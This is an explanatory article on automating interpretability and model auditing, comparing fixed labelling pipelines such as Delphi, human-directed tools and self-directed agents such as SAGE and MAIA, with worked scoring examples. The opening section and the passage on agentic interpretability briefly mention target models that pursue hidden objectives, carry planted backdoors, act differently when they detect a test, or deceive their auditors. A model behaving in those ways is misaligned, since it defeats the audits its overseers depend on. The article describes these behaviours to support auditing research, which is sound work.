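# Fixed pipelines, human-directed tools and autonomous agents in interpretability and model auditing

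## Three ways to automate the study of a model

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure for such a model, but they do not directly specify what it learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and how well people understand how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

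Model auditing is a related activity with a more practical aim. Auditors look for problems that ordinary use does not reveal in a model that seems well behaved. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing the "alignment audit", a systematic investigation into whether such a model is pursuing hidden objectives that its developers did not intend. Auditors also look for planted backdoors, where a secret trigger sets off a behaviour, and for evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently because its input looks like a test. Black-box auditors use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box auditors also read or change its internals.

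Both activities are slow by hand. Current methods can extract millions of candidate concepts from one model, and somebody has to interpret each one. Researchers have therefore given parts of the job to other language models. The model under study is called the target model, to distinguish it from the helper, the language model that helps to study it. Systems vary greatly in how much the helper decides for itself.

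### What there is to see inside a model

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. When a model processes "The sky is", the activations at "is" contain the information it uses to predict "blue".

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and near zero otherwise. If changing that activation also makes the model's output more or less likely to involve blue things, a researcher can reasonably say that the neuron represents blue. Many neurons, however, respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has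 dimensions, so the concepts must share dimensions. The survey treats this as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can mix concepts even when the model has enough dimensions to keep them separate.

Researchers therefore often look for features instead. A feature, in the sense that matters here, is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons. With only two neurons, a concept might correspond to "equal parts of both", and neither neuron would reveal it alone. The usual instrument for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of them. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few dictionary entries:

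h ≈ Dz

The columns of D are the directions, and z gives the strength of each, with most strengths at zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

One such feature might activate on Python code that reads and writes files. The autoencoder supplies only a direction and a set of numbers, so someone has to read the texts that activate the feature and work out what they share. Language models now commonly do this labelling. Even a clear label can mislead, because the feature it describes may play no part in what the model goes on to compute.

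A circuit is the set of attention heads and layers that together carry out one task. An attention head is a component that moves information from one token's position to another's. In the sequence A B C A B, for example, the natural continuation is C. In a small model with two layers, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a later head attends to the position with that information and makes C a more likely prediction. The two kinds of head form a circuit because they need each other to produce this prediction.

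Finding a plausible component is one thing and showing that it matters is another. Activation patching is a standard test. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, use a well-known example: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". A researcher runs a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer becomes "John", and saves the output of one attention head. The researcher then runs the original prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own. The effect of the head is

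effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M measures the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". If M falls from 3 to 1, to invent some numbers, the effect is 2, and the head evidently carries information about who should receive the drink. If M does not move, the head probably matters little for this prompt, unless other heads do the same work in parallel.

In activation steering, researchers add a direction, often a feature's direction, to a model's activations and observe how the output changes. The new activations are h + αv, where h is the original activations, v the direction and α the strength. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives way when the patient says it is probably just stress. To find a direction, researchers write pairs of texts, one that holds to an assessment under pressure and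 one that abandons it, and average the difference in activations between them. Adding that direction at every step of the chatbot's answer makes it less likely to back down. This is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but it does not explain the whole mechanism, since adding one direction can affect several features at once.

### Pipelines, tools and agents

Each of these operations requires choices, such as which head to patch or which feature to steer. The three ways to automate the work differ in who or what makes those choices.

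A **fixed pipeline** is a workflow whose steps and order people set in advance, with a language model carrying out some of the steps. For example, the model might read twenty texts and write a sentence about what they have in common, which ordinary code then passes to the next step. Haklay and colleagues describe researchers defining which experiments to run and the language model automating the analysis. The simplest output is a one-shot explanation, which the model writes in a single pass from evidence already gathered, with no follow-up experiments.

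A **human-directed tool** is an interactive system in which a person chooses the questions and follow-ups, and a language-model assistant runs the experiments to answer them. For example, the person might ask whether a feature also responds to French, and the assistant would write French sentences, run them through the target model and report the result.

An **open-ended agent** is a language model with tools that chooses its own next experiment and decides when to stop. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that patches a given attention head and returns the effect. Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

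A **staged loop** falls between a pipeline and an agent. Unlike a one-shot explanation, it repeats fixed stages (hypothesise, test, revise), and the language model carries out each stage and decides whether to repeat the loop. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) draws the same contrast, between labelling a feature once and treating its explanation as a series of experiments. But the model can't add stages, so it can't use activation steering unless someone wrote a stage for it, however useful steering would be.

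Anthropic's guide makes a similar distinction between "workflows", in which predefined code paths coordinate the models and tools, and "agents", in which the model directs its own process. Even a loop in which one model call writes an answer and another criticises it counts as a workflow. The guide recommends adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome, because workflows are predictable on well-defined tasks, whereas agents cost more and can compound their errors.

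### Five decisions

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of grading automation back to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has much more autonomy than a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

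A single level is too coarse for research, however. A system may choose all its own experiments while a person picks its subject and checks its report. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) deals with a similar difficulty by building its levels from four separate dimensions of authority. In the study of models, five decisions cover most of what matters:

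- what to study;
- which experiment to run;
- what to do after a result;
- when to stop;
- whether to accept the conclusion.

A person can make each decision on the spot, code can settle it in advance, or a language model can make it. The table shows what is typical for each decision, but real systems often differ.

| Decision | Fixed pipeline | Staged loop | Human-directed tool | Open-ended agent |
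|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to study | People, in advance | People, in advance | The person using it | Usually people, sometimes the agent |
| Which experiment to run | Code | Code sets the type of test, the model writes it | The person | The agent |
| What to do after a result | Code | The model, within the set stages | The person | The agent |
| When to stop | Code, after the last step | The model, often up to a limit | The person | The agent, often up to a limit |
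| Whether to accept the conclusion | A score, or people who read the output | A score or the model, then any reader | The person | The agent, then any reader |

The limits in the fourth row are common. Developers often cap the number of rounds an agent may take, so even a very free agent may stop only because it has reached the cap.

### One feature, handled three ways

Suppose feature 4,217 of a target model activates whenever a text reports that a planned event will not take place, but nobody knows this yet. The twenty texts that activate it most strongly all happen to involve the weather, such as a match called off for rain or a ferry cancelled in a gale.

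In a fixed pipeline, code collects the twenty texts and puts them into a prompt, and a language model writes "events cancelled because of bad weather". Code then passes this explanation to another model, which uses it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new texts. The score is middling because the feature also activates on a concert cancelled for a singer's sore throat. Anyone who reads the score can see that the explanation may be flawed, but this particular pipeline has no step for acting on it, so the code moves on to feature 4,218. The advantage is that each feature needs only a few model calls, which makes it practical to label every feature in the dictionary.

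A researcher with a human-directed tool looks at the same twenty texts and suspects that the weather in them is incidental. She asks the assistant for ten texts about cancellations with other causes, and the feature activates on all of them. It does not activate on texts about trains that are merely late. When she has the assistant steer with the feature, the target model's stories start to end in abandoned plans. She records the explanation as "planned events that will not happen". The work takes her most of an hour, and a colleague in a hurry might have accepted the weather explanation after a quick look.

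An open-ended agent has the same tools but no researcher directing it. It may think of the sore throat example, steer first, or compare feature 4,217 with its neighbours. It may reach the researcher's answer, or it may write three more sentences about storms, see the feature activate on all three, and stop with a confident but wrong report. The setup itself does not prevent the second outcome.

A staged loop would probably have done better than the pipeline here. It would have returned the middling score to the explaining model, which could have revised its explanation to "cancelled events" and tested again. The loop would not have discovered how the feature affects the target model's writing unless its designers had included a steering stage.

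In every version, somebody had already chosen feature 4,217. An agent given the broader instruction to find out how the target model represents changes of plan would also have had to choose which feature to study, and might never have found this one.

### The trouble with the word "agent"

A system's name does not show which of these arrangements it uses. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term "agent" still has no standard definition, and that people apply it to anything from a system that calls tools to one that adapts over time. It quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside Anthropic's, in which the model must direct its own process. The pipeline that labelled feature 4,217 could meet OpenAI's definition, since it processes thousands of features without help, but it does not meet Anthropic's, because code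 fixes the order of steps. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's guide, complains that most people who say "agent" assume that everyone else shares their definition.

Interpretability research has the same problem. Barez and colleagues describe a classical pipeline for explaining features in which the model that writes the explanation is called an "Investigator Agent" and the model that checks it a "Simulator Agent". Each has a single job at a fixed place in the sequence, and neither chooses an experiment. A system's tools don't reliably show how autonomous it is either. A programmer can write code that patches, steers and queries several language models for every feature in turn, and the result is still a fixed pipeline. To classify a system, one has to find out what happens after a surprising result and who or what chose that step.

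"Agentic interpretability" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean that agents carry out interpretability research on a target model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, use it to mean a conversation in which the target model itself helps its user understand it. The model takes the initiative, infers what the user knows and finds confusing, and adapts its explanations. In their hypothetical example, a chess-playing language model works out which ideas a player has already mastered, then sets puzzles to teach an idea that no human has had. This approach does not require a separate investigator.

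Kim and colleagues call "agentic" an overloaded term. They contrast their proposal with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals. They concede that conversation may miss important behaviours if the model is deceptive, and that inspective methods may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. An audit for hidden objectives is that kind of work, because the auditor cannot assume the target model will cooperate.

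Two related uses add to the confusion. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) develops statistical tools whose output a language model, rather than a person, can easily interpret. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, 2026) examines how well existing interpretability methods work when the system under study is an agent.

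## Explain, simulate, score: the fixed pipeline

Most systems that label neurons and features, including the pipeline with the "Investigator Agent" and the "Simulator Agent", follow a design from May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to check the explanations. They worked on the neurons directly because sparse autoencoders were not yet widely used.

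### Three steps for every neuron

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure. Code first runs 50,000 texts through the target model and keeps the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 receives these texts as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A separate call to GPT-4, the simulator, then gets the explanation and a text but no activations, and has to predict the activation at every token. Finally, code compares the predictions with the real activations:

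r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron and about 0 if the explanation is no help.

Suppose a neuron activates on "stop", but only after "don't", and GPT-4 has explained it as "the word 'stop'". One of the neuron's top texts is "We said don't stop the music". With invented numbers, and treating "don't" as a single token, the comparison might look like this:

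| | We | said | don't | stop | the | music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2 and 1.67, and the formula gives 70 / √(62 × 83.3), or about 0.97. The score is nearly perfect even though the explanation leaves out half of the pattern. If we add a second text, "Buses stop here on the hour", on which the neuron does not activate, the simulator again predicts 10 for "stop". Over all twelve tokens, r falls to 0.63.

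The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of texts. This was a difficulty for Bills and colleagues, who found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and noticed that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad. Most neurons activate rarely, so a sample of only random texts may contain hardly any activations to predict. For this reason, the team also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts.

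They had a stricter test as well. In ablation scoring, the researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the target model runs, and measure how far its predictions shift:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with the neuron held at its average)

A score of 1 means the model's predictions do not change, and 0 means the simulation is no better than a constant. This scoring method took too much compute to use widely, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.

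The results were modest. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores fell in later layers and dropped sharply for larger target models, which safety researchers most want to understand.

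The neurons themselves were part of the problem. In layer 10, their average score on the mixed texts was 0.147. When the team searched for directions in the activations instead of using single neurons, the average in that layer rose to 0.718. The search optimised each direction for this score, which biases the comparison in favour of directions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a neuron is often the wrong thing to explain.

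GPT-4 wrote each explanation and produced the numbers in each simulation, while people and code made all five decisions. The team also tried asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and having it revise its explanation based on the neuron's response. This raised scores, and later systems such as SAGE run a similar process in a loop.

### Delphi and the price of a score

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers better units to explain, but also far more of them. Simulation became the bottleneck because the simulator needs a long prompt and has to make a prediction for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated that applying existing methods to 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000.

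The group's answer was a pipeline now called Delphi, described by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Its explaining step is much like the original. Code runs 10 million tokens of text through the target model and selects 40 short texts that activate the feature. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weights model, receives these texts with the activating tokens marked and writes an explanation. The main change is in the scoring, which requires only yes-or-no answers. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should above all separate the texts that activate it from those that don't.

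In detection, a scoring model gets the explanation and five texts, and marks each as activating or not. If the explanation is "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", the model should accept a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The scoring model is given texts with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. For example, it should accept a highlight on "tight end" and reject one on "about" in a sentence about coaches. An explanation that identifies the right word but misses its context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

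Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, a description of the fuzzing test as the website Neuronpedia runs it, gives the scoring rule:

score = ½ (TP/P + TN/N)

P is the number of texts with correct highlights, and TP is how many of them the scoring model accepts. N is the number of texts that do not activate the feature, and TN is how many of those it rejects. The test uses 100 correctly highlighted texts, ten from each of ten bands of activation strength, and 100 non-activating texts with random tokens highlighted. If the scoring model accepts 80 of the correctly highlighted texts and rejects 90 of the non-activating ones, the explanation scores 0.85. Accepting every text gives 0.5, so that is the expected score for a useless explanation.

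The cheaper tests agreed with people about as well as simulation did. Human raters judged 81 explanations against the texts, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The difference in cost was much larger. Paulo and colleagues give these estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Scoring method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
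|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Providers of leading closed models do not release the probabilities that the cheaper form of simulation needs, so researchers who rely on those models have to pay for the more expensive form. Writing the explanations costs only about $200 per million features. On these figures, running both detection and fuzzing on a million features with Llama would cost about $12,600. EleutherAI estimated the cost of interpreting the 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or less than a tenth of a cent per feature, and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All prices are from 2024.

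Neuronpedia, a site where researchers browse and test features, now offers several of these fixed methods. Its *oai_token-act-pair* adapts OpenAI's original prompt, while *np_max-act-logits* imitates an Anthropic method and adds the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Paulo and colleagues used the site to release their explanations of features in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each autoencoder has between 16,000 and 262,000 features.

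Neuronpedia has since added newer models, including Gemma 4 31B. For one of a set of 131,000 features for that model, the site shows the explainer's reasoning. The texts that activate the feature most strongly concern medical research, a zip archive, a shooting and a person's name, and the explainer suggests that the feature might identify "specific linguistic structures or specific naming conventions". A researcher could test that guess with a few new texts, but the explainer has no way to request them.

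### Weak activations and near misses

An explanation based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly may fit only those texts. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer only top-activating texts, it wrote concise, specific explanations that worked poorly on texts with weaker activations. Scoring on the top texts alone would have hidden this problem. Sampling at random from all the texts that activate the feature helped, but made some explanations less accurate for the strongest activations. Sampling evenly across activation strengths made some explanations too broad to be useful.

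How much this matters depends on what weak activations do. EleutherAI found that they tend to be less related to the concept a feature seems to represent, so some of them may be noise. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's effect on a network's output is spread quite evenly across all inputs. If so, explaining the top activations covers only a small part of what the neuron does. That result is about neurons, and sparse features may behave differently. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, criticises crowdsourced human evaluations for also looking only at the top activations.

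The choice of non-activating texts is a separate problem. Detection draws them at random, and a random web page rarely has anything to do with tight ends, so the scoring model can reject it using almost any explanation in roughly the right area. Near misses, such as a sentence about a quarterback, would be a better test. EleutherAI tried this by taking the non-activating texts from the ten features most similar to the one under study. The scoring model's accuracy fell from above 80% to roughly chance. That drop is too large to ignore, although some of the texts may have been wrongly labeled non-activating, since similar features often activate on the same texts.

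The original explanations have the same weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checks whether GPT-2 neurons activate on all the texts that match their explanations and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates. EleutherAI also asked a model to write ten new texts from each explanation and measured the share that activated the feature, known as generative accuracy. For many explanations, none of the new texts activated the feature.

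Sometimes the problem is with the feature rather than its explanation. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might activate only on harmful requests but fail to activate on many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, without the feature's explanation, and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten that activate it.

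The test covered 2,061 features from an autoencoder with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People then compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, and rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples. The figure was 83% for texts that did activate the feature, so poor writing does not explain the failures.

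These shares are small (6% and 2%), but the study probably leaves out the hardest cases. Tian and colleagues had to discard rare features and features that did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed about four in five of the sampled features. A feature that misses half of its targets is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to use it as an alarm, and a high score does not rule this out.

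### Features that matter for what comes next

An explanation based on input texts can also miss what a feature does. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The same texts would activate it in both cases.

Delphi's developers found a feature of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6. In a smaller model, EleutherAI looked at a feature that activated on an apparently random mixture of punctuation and short function words. Llama could not identify a pattern until it was given the tokens that the feature promotes. These were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, so the feature is better described as promoting feminine pronouns.

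Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, turned this observation into a pipeline. Their cheapest method multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next tokens:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

W is that matrix, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and w contains one score for each token in the vocabulary. An explaining model receives the tokens with the highest and lowest scores and writes a description of the feature. Another method amplifies the feature while the model under study processes random texts and records which next tokens become more or less likely.

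The team tested each description in two ways. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the average activation was higher for the first five. For outputs, the team steered the target model with the feature and with each of two random features, and a judging model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

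Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those based on output tokens usually did better on the output test. The gap varied with the model and feature type, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points at its widest. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. For example, one feature activates on sentences about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Both descriptions are right, but they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" only when combined.

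Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases. In 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in 13 there was no clear relation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports a sharper division, in which features that clearly capture a pattern in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. Steering worked two to three times better once the researchers removed features with little understandable effect on the output.

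Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested 1,850 "dead" features, for which Neuronpedia had no activating text, using prompts built from the output tokens associated with each feature. They activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those from its MLP layers, the parts of the network that contain the neurons. Most of the successful prompts contained just a start-of-text marker and one other token. A pipeline that depends on a fixed collection of texts would have no explanation for any of these features.

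All of these remedies are fixed pipelines, and so is the method in *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which identifies the earlier tokens that caused a feature to activate and shows the explainer only those tokens. According to the paper, explainers without this help tend to produce descriptions like "variety of words on variety of topics". A pipeline can use outputs, near misses or weak activations if someone thinks to include them, but it must then use them for every feature, even when the first explanation was already good enough.

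### How much the score depends on the set-up

Researchers use automatic scores to compare autoencoders and explanation methods, often across papers with different texts and models. In July 2026 van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are stable enough for this. They worked with autoencoders for two target models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied four things that should ideally make little difference:

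- the collection of texts (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code);
- the random draw of activating texts from the same collection;
- the model that writes the explanations;
- the wording of the explanation, with its meaning unchanged.

They scored the features by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations are reserved for the concept in its explanation. To see whether features kept their scores from one run to the next, they calculated

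ICC = σ²between / (σ²between + σ²within)

where σ²between is the variance between features and σ²within is the variance in the same feature's score across runs. The ICC, or intraclass correlation coefficient, is close to 1 if features keep their scores and close to 0 if a feature's score in one run is almost no guide to its score in the next. The researchers regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second:

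| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The second row is the most worrying. A feature might reasonably score differently on Wikipedia and on code, but its scores on two random draws from the same collection should agree, and they hardly did. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance, except under fuzzing. But fuzzing was unreliable in other ways, since even a change of wording affected its scores. This fits poorly with Delphi's results, where fuzzing agreed best with human raters.

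Averages were much steadier than individual scores, with the mean detection score for Pythia varying only between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections. This may be why Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of dataset made little difference, since they compared averages, which can stay the same while individual features change rank. Reading the explanations doesn't reveal this instability either, because they remained similar even when their scores changed a lot.

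For both target models, the four choices together accounted for more of the variance in every score than the type of autoencoder did. The random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Which type of autoencoder scored higher could also depend on the test. Two types differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by 0.01 on fuzzing.

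The study was limited to a single scoring model and one layer of each target model, with at most 267 features in any condition. A low ICC can also mean that the features are all about equally explainable, which leaves little real difference to detect. The researchers measured the scores' consistency but not their accuracy. Still, a researcher who compares two methods on one draw of texts can't safely attribute a small difference to the methods. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also want papers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explaining model.

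When researchers compare a pipeline with an agent, both likewise need to explain the same features and be tested on the same texts, preferably over several draws. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of autonomy may come from a lucky sample.

### The case for pipelines

The obvious argument for a fixed pipeline is cost, since at the prices above a laboratory can label every feature of a model for less than it would pay a researcher for a few weeks' work. The labels are not much worse than the alternatives from a single pass. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama's explanations scored about as well as a person's and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were not much better, although the researchers had tuned the prompt for Llama. Asking Llama to reason step by step took longer and did not significantly improve the results.

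Anyone with a pipeline's code can also rerun the same steps and change one of them, which is how van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw matters so much. The answer may still vary between runs, because language models usually involve some randomness. An agent that chooses its own experiments may take different steps each time, which makes it harder to tell which step caused a different result.

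Finally, the pipeline treats every feature the same way, without skipping dull ones or spending longer on promising ones, so researchers can draw conclusions about whole populations of features. This let Paulo and colleagues show that autoencoder features are easier to explain than neurons, and that larger dictionaries score better. Tian and colleagues, using their own fixed procedure, found that larger dictionaries have lower average sensitivity. The two results differ on whether larger dictionaries are better, and neither would mean much if the system had spent far longer on some features than on others.

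EleutherAI suggested combining the approaches by using methods that need little compute to map all the features, then having agents investigate those where the methods disagreed. This is a sensible way to use agents, which need more compute, but it depends on the scores picking out the right features. Evidence from van der Ben and colleagues suggests that scores from a single draw of texts would often pick the wrong ones.

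## Explainers that test their own hypotheses

An explaining model can check a pipeline's doubtful labels by writing new inputs, observing how the target model responds and revising its explanation. Researchers first tried this on artificial functions and image models. Two newer systems, SAGE and InterpAgent, apply it to sparse autoencoder features.

### Early agents: FIND and MAIA

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions with known behaviour. Some are formulas or operations on strings of letters, while others imitate a neuron that responds to a single topic. A language model could run each function on inputs it chose, look at the outputs, try more inputs and decide when to write a description. This made it an open-ended agent, although it had only one tool.

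One of the functions responded to road transport. GPT-4 began with six everyday words and got 0.98 for "car" but almost zero for "cat" and "house". It then tried "bicycle" (0.41), "airplane" (0.001), "bus" (0.98) and "boat" (0.0004). After a final batch that included "motorcycle" and "helicopter", it correctly concluded that the function responds to ground transport.

Even so, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues also gave GPT-4 ten fixed inputs for each function, two of them related to the answer, and compared three arrangements. Guessing would succeed about a third of the time:

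| Type of function | Agent alone | Fixed inputs, no experiments | Fixed inputs, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

When the function was about a topic, the agent did much worse than a model that ran no experiments. It tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which give no hint of a function about arachnids. It also missed small irregular regions. In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham attributes this to too little sampling in those regions. Experiments helped most when the agent had a good place to start, and SAGE and InterpAgent both begin with texts that activate the feature.

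*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that gives GPT-4V more tools and uses it to study neurons in image models. MAIA writes short programs that can fetch the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. On a set of artificial neurons, human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to an expert's 53% of the time. But a person still had to watch for confirmation bias and for conclusions based on too few images.

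Researchers have continued to build on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools so that the agent can write code more freely and reuse earlier results. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts but prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds.

### How SAGE tests an explanation

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended repeated testing to the features of language models. GPT-5 plays all four of the system's roles (explainer, designer, analyzer and reviewer).

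The explainer reads the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and writes four competing explanations. For each one, GPT-5 then writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. Code runs this text through the target model and records the activation, and the analyzer chooses one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The text activates the feature strongly, as predicted | Keep the explanation |
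| Reject | Repeated tests fail or contradict the explanation | Drop the explanation |
| Refine | The result partly matches the prediction | Reword the explanation and write a new test |
| Refute | The result contradicts the prediction | Keep the explanation for now and try a different text |

Despite its name, "refute" gives the explanation another chance. The loop ends when SAGE has accepted or rejected every explanation, or when it reaches the turn limit. The reviewer then looks for gaps in the evidence and can request two or three more tests per explanation. Its prompt allows three reviews and then requires a conclusion, however weak the evidence. SAGE can accept several explanations for one feature, which is useful when the feature responds to unrelated things.

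SAGE runs a staged loop. GPT-5 has considerable control over the content of each test, but every test consists of writing a text and measuring the feature's activation on it. SAGE cannot steer with the feature, so its tests don't show how the feature affects the target model's output.

### From "n't" to "can't"

Feature 24,625 in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weights model, is a best-case example of the loop. Neuronpedia labels it "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the feature did not activate on "won't" in SAGE's second test or on "don't" in its tenth. SAGE's final explanation is that the feature detects the "'t" that follows "can" and occasionally activates moderately on other tokens.

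SAGE narrowed other labels in the same way. Neuronpedia describes feature 5,125 in layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B as mentions of multithreading and thread safety, especially locks. SAGE found that the feature activates on locking commands in several programming languages, but not on "He turned the lock on the door." To include tests like this, the designers of a fixed pipeline would have to anticipate a different confusion for every feature.

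### What generative accuracy rewards

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot explanations. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same activating texts. The main measure was generative accuracy. A language model reads only the explanation and writes N sentences, and the score is

generative accuracy = (number of sentences with pᵢ > 0.5 × p_max) / N

where pᵢ is the highest activation on any token of sentence i, and p_max is the highest activation in the ten original texts. If p_max is 40 and six of ten new sentences exceed 20, the explanation scores 0.6.

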